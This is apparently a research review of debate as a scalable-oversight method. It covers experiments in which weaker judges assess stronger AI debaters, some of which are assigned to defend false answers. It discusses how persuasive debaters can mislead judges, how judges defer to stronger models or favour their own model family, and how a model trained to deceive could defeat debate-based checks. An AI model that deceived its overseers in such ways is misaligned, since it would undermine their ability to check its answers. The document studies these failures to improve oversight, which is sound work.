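# Debate when the judge sees everything but reasons less well than the debaters

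## Debate, and the difference between a judge who lacks information and one who lacks ability

Debate is a way to supervise an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which is meant to let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger AI system accurately.

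The need arises from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a true answer from a false one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once raters can't do this, training only teaches a model to sound truthful.

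### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human supervisor can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn those by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for the person to perform, but the person can still recognise a good result. For still harder tasks, even a fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its accusation might be false, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the exchange becomes a debate.

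In their version, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge names the winner. The game is zero-sum. During training, copies of a model debate each other, and the judge's verdict is used to reinforce whatever won. After training, a user can skip the debate and use the opening answer, because the model has learned to give answers that would survive a debate.

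Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and an analogy with complexity theory suggests that a limited judge could then settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone.

Two of their examples show how a debate might help. In the first, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until a debater has no reply left, rather than weigh every consideration about both places. The second example is the board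 game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by a very strong program is good, but can watch two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score at the end.

The examples differ in how much the judge can see, and this difference matters for the work on debate after 2018. In Go, the whole position is on the board and the rules settle who won, whereas the judge of the holiday debate has to take someone's word for how long it takes to get a passport.

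### Baselines and scores

The simplest baseline for any debate experiment is direct answering, in which the same judge answers the same question without reading any arguments. The gain over direct answering is the judge's score after a debate minus the judge's score from answering directly.

Michael and colleagues introduced a different baseline, consultancy. A single AI system or human expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a lone expert may be misleading the person giving the feedback.

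The coin toss strongly affects the score. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compute accuracy in consultancy as the average of the share of right verdicts when the consultant defends the correct answer and the share when it defends the wrong one. If a judge believes every consultant, the judge scores 100% on the first, 0% on the second and 50% overall. The invented figures below show how this affects the score of a judge who would score 70% alone.

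| Procedure | How the judge behaves | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Answers alone | 70% |
| Consultancy | Always believes the consultant | 50% |
| Consultancy | Accepts 95% of correct claims and rejects 35% of wrong ones | 65% |
| Open consultancy, with a consultant who is right 90% of the time | Always believes the consultant | 90% |

If this judge scores 68% after reading debates, debate has beaten consultancy by 3 to 18 points, but the judge would still have done better with no help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Google DeepMind's study of nine datasets, that the coin toss probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

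The last row of the table lists open consultancy as a remedy, along with its drawback. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes letting the consultant argue for the answer it would itself choose, training it to be as convincing as possible, and then adopting its choice. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, this training should favour the truth, even in a system that would rather deceive. Roger recommends that debate researchers use open consultancy instead of assigned consultancy.

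One of Michael's team replied under the post that the even split had a purpose. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can defer to it on every question and score 90% "while not supervising it at all". With an even split, the judge learns nothing from which side the model takes, so any gain must come from the procedure. Both points seem right, but they apply to different uses. Assigned consultancy helps to compare two ways of arguing. Anyone who wants correct answers from a strong model has to ask whether debate beats both the judge alone and deferring to the model. Even then, an overall score can hide the most important number, which is how often the judge notices that the stronger system is wrong. A judge who always defers never notices.

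Two further terms concern the debaters. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, is a score computed from wins and losses, and here it measures how often a debater persuades the judge. In the formula that Khan and colleagues use, a debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of debates, and one rated 400 points above wins about 91%. Each debater argues both sides of each question, so an easy assignment does not inflate its rating. Ratings can be calculated without an answer key, so they can be used on questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers who have the key can rate the same model separately for debates in which it defends the correct answer and debates in which it defends the wrong one. The difference between the two ratings shows how much defending the correct answer helps.

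Best-of-N makes a debater more persuasive without training it. The model writes N candidate arguments, and another model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. Khan and colleagues mostly used N = 16, and the 2024 nine-dataset study used N = 4. The method can substitute for training because both select for whatever convinces a judge, though best-of-N does so much more weakly.

### The hidden-story experiments

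Irving and colleagues expected that some questions would be too large for a judge to read, so they let the debaters reveal small parts of the material, provided that a debater could not fake what it revealed. Debating whether a coin landed heads is not useful if the coin stays covered. In their one experiment, two agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

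This is an information gap, because the debaters can read material that the judge cannot. The best-known later experiments created one by letting only the debaters read science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a set of hard comprehension questions about long texts. Because the stories were fictional, general knowledge was of almost no use. Debaters could quote short passages, and software showed the judge which quotations really occurred in the text.

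Michael and colleagues used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, and human judges. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, the team found no difference between debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues later found a clear difference with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% alone, while AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. When the debaters were made more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

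These are large gains, and much of the help came from quotations. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the debaters could give only quotations, only arguments, or both. An AI judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, since a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily without quotations. Of the human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Poor choice of quotations by the debater on the correct side contributed to 67% of the human judges' wrong verdicts in debates. Choosing the right passage takes skill, and an opponent helps by quoting what the other side left out, but most of what the judge lacked was the text itself.

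The AI judge was also well able to use the story. It scored about 76% after a debate and 92.5% when the researchers gave it the text. The debate recovered roughly 60% of the accuracy lost by hiding the text.

Debate did not help judges in an earlier set of experiments on the same questions. In those experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) let judges look at the story for a limited time, as Arnesen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The 2022 debates were also shorter, and the judge could not question the debaters. Michael and colleagues list all of these as possible reasons the results differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of hiding the story.

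### What a debater can offer when nothing is hidden

Khan and colleagues say the main limit of their design is that experts and non-experts differ only in access to information, whereas future models may also reason better than their supervisors. A 2024 study of nine datasets starts from this objection. It describes hiding the article from the judge as an artificial restriction and predicts that superhuman systems will differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. When judges saw the same material as the debaters, debate gave little or no gain over direct answering.

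In a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters know more or reason better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the gap in terms of accuracy. Each participant has a capability κ, and its accuracy when answering alone is f(κ), where f is an increasing function. The judge's κ is usually lower than that of either expert. Experimenters mostly rely on a rougher measure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose a debater that outperforms their AI judges on public benchmarks, and recruited human judges without expertise in the subject. They acknowledge that the measure is limited, but argue that it captures a broad range of abilities, including persuasion.

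The change also affects what an experiment can show. A judge who has not read the story is close to guessing between two answers. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%. A judge who sees the whole question often knows something already, so listening to a debate can raise their accuracy less and lower it more. Experimenters also have no hidden text to give the judge afterwards to measure how well they could have done. The natural comparison is with the debaters' own accuracy, which a judge could match by deferring to them.

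A single capability score also doesn't show why a judge is weak. One judge may score 70% alone because it lacks facts, and another because it cannot work through the problem, so a debater can offer them different kinds of help.

Suppose first that the judge lacks a fact needed to decide whether caesium or gallium melts at the lower temperature. One debater correctly gives 28.5 °C for caesium and 29.8 °C for gallium, while the other puts caesium at 30.5 °C. The judge cannot work out which figure is right by reasoning alone, and a longer debate may only produce more assertions. Khan and colleagues call this kind of knowledge parametric, meaning that a model absorbed it in training and often cannot cite a source for it. The judge sees the same question as the debaters but still lacks information, as with the covered coin. If a false claim clashes with something the judge does know, an opponent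 can point out the clash. Otherwise the judge needs a reference work, a database or an experiment, so that the debaters can point to evidence the judge is able to verify, as they did with the stories.

Debate is more promising when the judge lacks ability rather than information, at least where the judge can follow an argument it could not have produced. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether the square root of 3 is a fraction of two whole numbers. The debater on the wrong side offers 17,320,508 divided by 10,000,000, which a pocket calculator seems to confirm. Its opponent replies that the square of 17,320,508 would then have to equal 3 followed by fourteen zeros, but the square of a number ending in 8 ends in 4. A judge who could never have proved that the root is irrational can verify this in a few seconds, without trusting either side. The opponent has found the error in the wrong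 argument and reduced the dispute to a step the judge can check, without adding any outside facts. Playing out a game of Go similarly reduces a dispute about a move to counting points.

Sometimes there is no such step, or neither debater finds it. If the decisive line of a proof uses a theorem the judge does not understand, the judge sees one debater assert that the line is valid and the other deny it. It may then rely on features of the arguments that have little to do with truth. Khan and colleagues found this even in their reading task. When they told debaters to write longer arguments, an AI judge favoured the longer ones, so they imposed strict word limits.

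On many hard questions, the judge lacks both information and ability. A graduate-level chemistry problem may require knowing a reaction the judge has never learned and then making several deductions from it. A debater can lay out the deductions for the judge to check, but they give the judge no more reason to accept the conclusion than it has to believe that the reaction occurs.

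## Nine datasets and four model judges: the 2024 study

The 2024 nine-dataset study was the first broad test of debate on questions where the judge sees everything the debaters see. The team at Google DeepMind used five text datasets of this kind, covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and graduate-level science. For comparison, they added three datasets with an article that only the debaters could read and one with images that everyone could see. They drew 128 questions from each dataset and made about five million calls to language models.

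Every question had one right answer and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played both debaters. Debates ran for three rounds, with turns of up to 150 words. Both sides wrote at the same time, so a debater could respond to its opponent only in the next round. Each debater reasoned in private before writing. Gemini 1.5 Pro also rated four candidate arguments for each turn, and the debater used the highest-rated one (best-of-4).

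Four models acted as judges. The weakest was Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro came next and were roughly level, and the best was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. By default, judges had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, both after a debate and when answering directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro also played the consultant, arguing once for each answer to every question.

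### The five datasets that hide nothing

| Dataset | Typical question | The two answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A high-school or college exam question in mathematics, science or the humanities | The correct option and a random wrong one |
| TruthfulQA | A question that tempts models to repeat a common falsehood, or one such as when an AI first beat a professional at Go | A true answer and a false one |
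| PrOntoQA | A logic puzzle: given some rules and the fact that Fae is a cat, is it true that Fae is not herbivorous? | Two chains of reasoning, one of them with its statements negated |
| GSM8KQA | A school word problem: Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, so how many hours will 120 pages take? | Two short Python programs, only one of which computes the right number |
| GPQA | A graduate-level problem in biology, chemistry or physics, such as predicting the product of a series of reactions | The correct option and a random wrong one |

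GPQA is by far the hardest of the five for people. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *GPQA*, found that experts in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with free use of the web. Those questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The DeepMind experiments used two options, which raises the score from guessing to 50%, and a wrong option picked at random will often not be the most tempting one. So the human scores show how hard the subject matter is, but they can't serve as a baseline for the model judges.

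The datasets also differ in what a weak judge might lack. A PrOntoQA puzzle contains every rule needed to solve it, and a GSM8KQA problem needs only arithmetic and the ability to read a simple program, so a judge who fails on these lacks ability. MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA also test knowledge. The researchers pooled all five datasets when they tested whether debate helped, so opposite effects on different kinds of question could cancel out.

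The researchers generated the programs in GSM8KQA with Gemini 1.0 Pro, keeping one that gave the right number and one that did not for each question. When Gemini 1.0 Pro judged these questions, it was therefore choosing between two programs it had written, one of which contained its own mistake.

### Results for each judge

On these five datasets, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Whether debate also beat direct answering depended on the judge.

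| Judge | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden | Debate against direct answering, article hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse | No better |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Better |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse | Better |

The p-values come from a permutation test. The researchers shuffled the labels "debate" and "direct answering" within each question's paired results 10,000 times and counted how often shuffling produced a difference as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5 this happened about 3.7% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold.

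In the middle column, only GPT-3.5 shows a significant gain over direct answering, and this is weak evidence. Even if debate never made any difference, four independent tests would have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The results for Gemini 1.0 Pro don't rule out a gain. For a judge that scores around 70% on 640 questions (five datasets of 128), the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so an experiment of this size can easily miss a gain of two points.

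The team consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges and conclude that debate helped these two slightly or not at all. They set aside Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was no weaker than the debaters, and Gemma 7B because it was probably too weak to benefit much from a debate. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Pro fits the study's purpose. Excluding Gemma 7B is more questionable, since a person supervising a far more capable system might be in a similar position. But Gemma 7B gained nothing even when the debaters could quote from an article it had not seen, so it may have been unable to use any transcript.

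The image dataset, MMMU, consists of college-level questions about pictures and diagrams. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it served as both judge and debaters. As judge, it did significantly worse with consultancy than with the other procedures, but the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant (p = 0.11).

### When the judge is the same model as the debaters

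Khan and colleagues had already tried debate without a hidden text, in an appendix to their work on the science-fiction stories. GPT-4 argued for both answers and judged the debates, using questions from public benchmarks including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They compared debate with three ways for the model to answer alone: immediately, after seeing five worked examples, and after reasoning step by step. Debate beat all three only on TruthfulQA.

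One possible explanation was that the judge had too little room to improve, because it already scored above 70% alone on all these datasets. Khan and colleagues therefore tried GPQA, expecting debate might do better where the judge's own accuracy was low. Debate didn't help there either. They concluded that an information gap matters when testing debate with models up to GPT-4 Turbo, because it forces the judge to rely on the debaters.

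These experiments could not show whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model, because the judge and the debaters were equally strong. They do show that two opposing arguments don't reliably help a model answer better than it could alone. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro were similar, even though its debaters had the advantage of reasoning in private before writing, while the judge had to answer at once.

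### The same science questions with a hidden explanation

The 2024 nine-dataset study includes a comparison designed to separate the two kinds of gap. GPQA's questions come with expert explanations of why the correct answer is right. In one version of the task, the debaters could read the explanation and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. In the other, the judge and debaters all saw only the question and two answers.

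The team report that Khan and colleagues' findings on the stories carry over to the other datasets with a hidden text, which include GPQA with the explanation. They report no general gain from debate for the group that contains GPQA without the explanation. This is what one would expect if debate mostly works by passing on information. But they tested significance for groups of datasets, not for GPQA alone. With 128 questions and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so even a moderate difference between the two versions of GPQA would be hard to establish.

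The explanation also has two effects besides giving the debaters information the judge lacks. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Pro may not know which answer is correct or why, so having it can make the model a better debater. It also favours the debater defending the correct answer, because the opponent has to quote from a text written to explain that answer. If debate works better with the explanation, either of these effects could be the cause, as well as the information gap itself.

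In all three datasets with a hidden text, every judge, even Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the text and answer directly. Debate conveyed the text less well than giving the judge the text did, so these datasets cannot show whether debate helps a judge who has all the material but doesn't understand it well enough.

### Changes to the procedure

The researchers also varied the debates and the judge's instructions to see whether another design would help. Most changes made little difference.

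Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Each debater was told to list the biggest flaws in its opponent's argument in the second round, and to answer the criticisms it had received in the third. A one-round debate has only two opening arguments, written independently, so the judges did about as well without any rebuttals. This is awkward for debate, since its main attraction is that an opponent can expose a lie. The researchers call the result a mildly negative sign, but add that training might teach debaters to make better use of later rounds.

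Submitting the best of four arguments a debater wrote, instead of the first, did not substantially improve the judge's accuracy, although Elo ratings suggest it made the debater somewhat more persuasive. The researchers consider this another mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

Showing the judge six solved examples did not consistently improve results. It sometimes made Gemma 7B perform worse, and the model gave no usable answers when judging debates on the stories, on GPQA with the hidden explanation and on GSM8KQA. The researchers suspect that the longer text confused it, which supports their view that Gemma 7B was too weak for the task.

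Turn order did not significantly affect the judge's accuracy, even though, when the debaters wrote one after the other, the second could rebut the first's final argument without facing a reply. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debate than in the other procedures. Running every question in both orders did not remove this bias, and the team concluded that randomising the order of the answers was enough.

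Letting the judge reason step by step before its verdict was the only change that tended to hurt, although in some cases it had no significant effect. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that a weak judge that works through the problem itself may then disregard the debaters' reasoning, which is probably better than its own. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. If it is right, a judge gains most from a debate by trusting what it reads, which is dangerous when one debater is arguing for something false.

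### What went wrong in 24 debates

The team also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the wrong verdict, 12 on PrOntoQA and 12 on TruthfulQA.

On PrOntoQA, the judge's own logical errors caused 11 of the 12 mistakes. In the remaining one, the debater on the correct side argued badly. The losing debater had often found the exact flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to act on it. Suppose the rules say that carnivores are not herbivorous, and one debater's reasoning says that they are. The opponent can point to the line, and the judge can compare it with the rule. Debate should work best in such cases, because the judge needs no outside knowledge to check the disputed step.

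The errors on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous, and the debater on the wrong side found a reading that suited its answer. Two came from poor arguments on the correct side and one from a logical error by the judge. In two more, the judge was inattentive and the debater steered it towards only part of the question. The last required checking a fact against an outside source.

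The sample is small and contains only failures, so it cannot show how often a good rebuttal succeeds. The judge was also the strongest of the four, and no weaker than the debaters. But the PrOntoQA cases show that a debater can find the flaw and still lose, even when the judge has all the information it needs.

### Open debate

In the main experiments, the debaters and the consultant had to defend whichever answer they were assigned. A developer using debate to train a model would more likely let the model state its own answer and ask the judge to assess it. The team therefore introduced open debate and compared it with open consultancy. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would choose, and the other argues for the alternative.

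The researchers reused their existing debates to study open debate. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each question directly and treated the debater defending that answer as the protagonist. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the consultant defended Gemini's answer. Every debate already had one side defending that answer, so a judge's overall accuracy is the same in open debate as in ordinary debate. Consultancy changes much more, because a consultant who previously argued for the wrong answer half the time now does so only when Gemini is mistaken.

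The model chose the correct answer 84% of the time on the five datasets with nothing hidden, 88% with a hidden text and 71% with images. The most useful comparison is on the 16% of questions in the first group where it chose the wrong answer.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate, judges rejected the model's wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected a few more of its correct ones.

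Because correct choices are much more common, a small loss on them can cancel a large gain on the wrong ones. The figures below are invented, except for the model's 84% accuracy.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate | Always deferring to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the model's correct choices | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Judge rejects the model's wrong choices | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% | 84% |

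In this example, open debate more than doubles the share of errors the judge catches without raising overall accuracy. The study's actual results were similar. Where nothing was hidden, the strongest judge was about as accurate in open debate as in open consultancy, while the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate. Debate's clear advantage over consultancy in the main experiments therefore depended on assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time.

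Whether the trade is worth it depends on how a developer uses the verdict. Someone who only wants the most correct answers might do better with open consultancy or by deferring to the model. For training, the errors matter more, because a judge who approves the model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers will reinforce both. The finding also weakens Roger's case for open consultancy, which relied on true answers being easier to argue for. These judges found the consultant's false choices about as convincing as its true ones. However, he proposed training the consultant to be as persuasive as possible, whereas the study only gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions.

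The evidence on caught errors rests on fairly few questions, about 100 (16 per cent of 640) spread over five datasets. These questions are probably harder than average, since the strongest model got them wrong. The team give this as the reason judges did worse against a wrong consultant in open consultancy than in the assigned version, where the consultant was given wrong answers to defend on easy and hard questions alike. They suggest trying a further version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may defend the same one.

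### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

Khan and colleagues had found that judges reached more accurate verdicts on the stories when the debaters were more persuasive. This result matters for training because a model trained to win debates will become more persuasive, whatever else it learns. The 2024 nine-dataset study repeated the test on a wider range of questions.

The team used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. They sampled 512 pairings for one-round debates, had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge them, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Their formula divides the rating difference by 500 instead of the usual 400, so a 100-point lead means winning about 61% of debates rather than 64%.

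More highly rated debaters produced more accurate verdicts when the text was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied less. The team suggest that a judge who can see the whole question depends less on what the debaters tell it. They describe the link between persuasiveness and accuracy as weaker than in Khan and colleagues' work, and say that the earlier result may not be robust beyond the stories.

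All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, particularly on the datasets with nothing hidden. This is consistent with the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but it could also be because a judge who can already answer most questions will tend to side with the correct debater, however well either side argues. Better evidence for the claim would be a truth advantage that grows as debaters become more skilled. Khan and colleagues saw this on the stories, but there was no clear trend on the datasets with nothing hidden.

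This test is also limited by its main judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was at least as strong as every debater. The main ratings therefore don't show how a weaker judge would rate stronger models. Ratings from Gemini 1.0 Pro were broadly similar, except that Gemma 7B did relatively better. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest, and the team speculate that the judges preferred arguments by models from their own family.

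### The team's interpretation

The researchers regard debate as more promising than consultancy and describe their results overall as weakly promising. They say stronger evidence would require debate to beat direct answering by a significant margin and, where a text is hidden from the judge, to match a judge who has read it. They did not find this, and they name improving on direct answering as a key challenge for later experiments.

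The researchers remain optimistic about debate for several reasons. The most important is that they only prompted the models to debate, whereas the theory behind debate concerns models that have learned, over many debates, what persuades a given judge. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, so judges with some practice might do better.

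The debaters may also have been poor at defending falsehoods, because their developers had trained them to be honest, among other things. If so, the experiments could make debate look safer than it would be with a model that is willing and able to deceive. The team recommend repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful. They also note that they used no human judges and that the debaters were far from superhuman in many respects.

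All four judge models have long been superseded. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, and the judges included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and much smaller open models. Judges as capable as GPT-5.2 may no longer make the basic logical errors that led Gemini 1.5 Pro to wrong verdicts on PrOntoQA, so the 2024 results for individual judges are a poor guide to how a current model would judge the same debates.

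## Mathematics problems and trained judges: follow-ups of 2024 and 2025

The 2024 nine-dataset study left open whether debate had helped so little because of the method itself or because the judges had never practised judging debates. Two forum posts followed up on it later that year. One repeated part of the study on mathematics problems with a wider range of debaters, and the other trained the judges. A 2025 workshop paper then proposed a different way to score such experiments.

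### Seven debaters on school mathematics

In *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) used 100 problems from GSM8K, the collection of school word problems behind the GSM8KQA dataset. "Inference-only" means they prompted existing models without training any. For each problem, they generated a wrong answer and a worked solution leading to it, so the judge had two answers to choose between.

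Seven models served as debaters: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and three small open Llama models from Meta. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B served as judges. Each debate lasted a single turn, so the debaters never answered each other. The baselines were direct answering and consultancy with an assigned answer.

Debate did not consistently beat direct answering, and it beat consultancy only slightly. The paper reports that its findings "basically replicate" the 2024 results, but the sample is small. With 100 problems and a judge who is right 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Seven debaters produce more debates, but on the same 100 problems. An experiment of this size could rule out a very large gain but not a moderate one.

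The team also matched every debater against every other and calculated Elo ratings. Verdicts were not more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

| Judge | Most persuasive debater | Least persuasive debater | GPT-4o's rank out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4o | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B | 6 |
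| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B | 5 |

All four judges rated GPT-3.5 Turbo above GPT-4o, a much more capable model, so skill at mathematics did not decide who won these debates. Training in effect selects the debater that wins most often, and with these judges it would have selected the weaker of the two OpenAI models.

Panickssery and colleagues see some evidence that judges prefer debaters similar to themselves, as the DeepMind team had also suspected. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger model in its family. Similarity can't fully explain the judges' preferences, since GPT-4o ranked itself fifth. GPT-4o may have argued weakly for false answers, which would lower its overall rating even if it defended true answers well, but the combined rankings cannot confirm this.

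### Training the judge

The 2024 nine-dataset study suggested that debate might beat direct answering if the judge had a little training in judging. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a 2024 forum post by Charlie George, tests this idea.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions with ten options each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option to set against the correct one. This made the choice harder than in the DeepMind experiments, where the wrong option was picked at random. GPT-4o played both debaters. They wrote their opening statements independently, then replied to each other for the rest of a three-turn debate, reasoning in private before each reply.

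George fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini (a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o) as judges, training each model further on 500 examples. Each example was a complete debate with the correct answer. For comparison, George also trained a "blind" judge from each model on the same questions and answers without the debates. George then tested all the judges on 1,000 new questions. Those reading debates judged each question twice, once with the debaters in each order, and George averaged the results.

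| Model fine-tuned as judge | Blind judge | Debates between copies of the judge's own base model | Debates between GPT-4o debaters | The same, with best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 69.75% | 73.15% | 75.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 77.65% | 79.25% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4o | 79.80% | 82.85% (not significant) | | |

GPT-4o's debates improved GPT-4o mini's score by about six points. GPT-3.5 gained just under four, or six with best-of-4, though George describes the gain as about six points for both weaker judges. With 1,000 questions, a difference of four points is close to what chance could produce between two independent groups. Testing both judges on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, and George reports that the improvement is statistically significant. But George gives only one figure for each condition, so it is unclear how much the scores would change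 if the judges were trained again.

Training the judge mattered. When GPT-3.5 judged the same kinds of debate without fine-tuning, none of the debaters raised its accuracy above the blind judge's 69.2%. This problem can persist with newer models. Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that debate raised the accuracy of an untrained GPT-5.2 judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant.

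George also tried debate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and it did not help. Those attempts relied on prompting alone because GPQA has too few questions to train a judge, whereas the MMLU-Pro experiment used 1,500 questions. So the evidence for training judges comes from a single dataset, which George describes as roughly high-school level, and not from questions on which a supervisor would need the most help.

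### What the blind judge controls for

A judge fine-tuned on 500 exam questions might improve without learning anything about debates. It could pick up some chemistry or law, or learn to spot the kind of wrong option that Claude tends to choose. The blind judge could have learned the same things from the questions and answers. If the judge that reads the debates still does better on new questions, the debates must be helping.

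This control comes from Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, another forum post. Radhakrishnan fine-tuned judges from Claude 2 on debates about the science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the blind judge's stayed at about 67%. The blind judge's lack of improvement was unsurprising, because it could only memorise the answers to its training questions. The control matters more on MMLU-Pro, where the same subjects recur and something learned from one question may help with another.

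George's comparison deals fairly well with the worry that training teaches the judge the subject, but the training debates contained explanations that the blind judge never saw. George could test whether the debate-trained judge learned from these explanations by giving it new questions without debates. If it still beat the blind judge, it must have learned some of the subject from the transcripts.

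A harder problem is that a judge can benefit from debates without learning to evaluate arguments. At least three other things could explain the gain.

The judge may have benefited more from extra reasoning than from the debaters' opposition. The debaters reason step by step before replying, so the transcript contains worked reasoning. GPT-4o mini gained 4.65 points from debaters that were copies of its own base model and so no more capable than it was. That was about three-quarters of its gain from GPT-4o's debates. Radhakrishnan had proposed a second baseline, a blind judge allowed to reason step by step before answering, but George reports no such comparison. The explanation fits GPT-3.5 less well, because that judge gained almost nothing from its own model's debates but four points from GPT-4o's.

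The judge may also have learned to tell which answer GPT-4o itself judged correct. George notes that the debaters' training to be helpful and harmless may have weakened their arguments for answers they "know" to be false. A judge shown 500 debates labelled with the correct answer could learn to recognise that weakness. This skill would not help against a model that had learned to argue as convincingly for false answers as for true ones.

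Finally, a judge that learns which side GPT-4o believes is learning to defer to GPT-4o. A blind judge made from a slightly later version of GPT-4o scored 79.8%, which beats the GPT-3.5 judge's best result and matches GPT-4o mini's. On these figures, someone who only wanted correct answers could have skipped the debates and asked GPT-4o. A more informative test would count how often the trained judge sides against GPT-4o on questions that GPT-4o gets wrong. Without that count, the experiment shows that trained judges make good use of a stronger model's debates, but not that they can catch its mistakes.

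### Persuasive debaters and a judge trained on GPT-4o

The trained GPT-3.5 judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings. Neither the DeepMind team nor Panickssery and colleagues had clearly found this pattern on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge.

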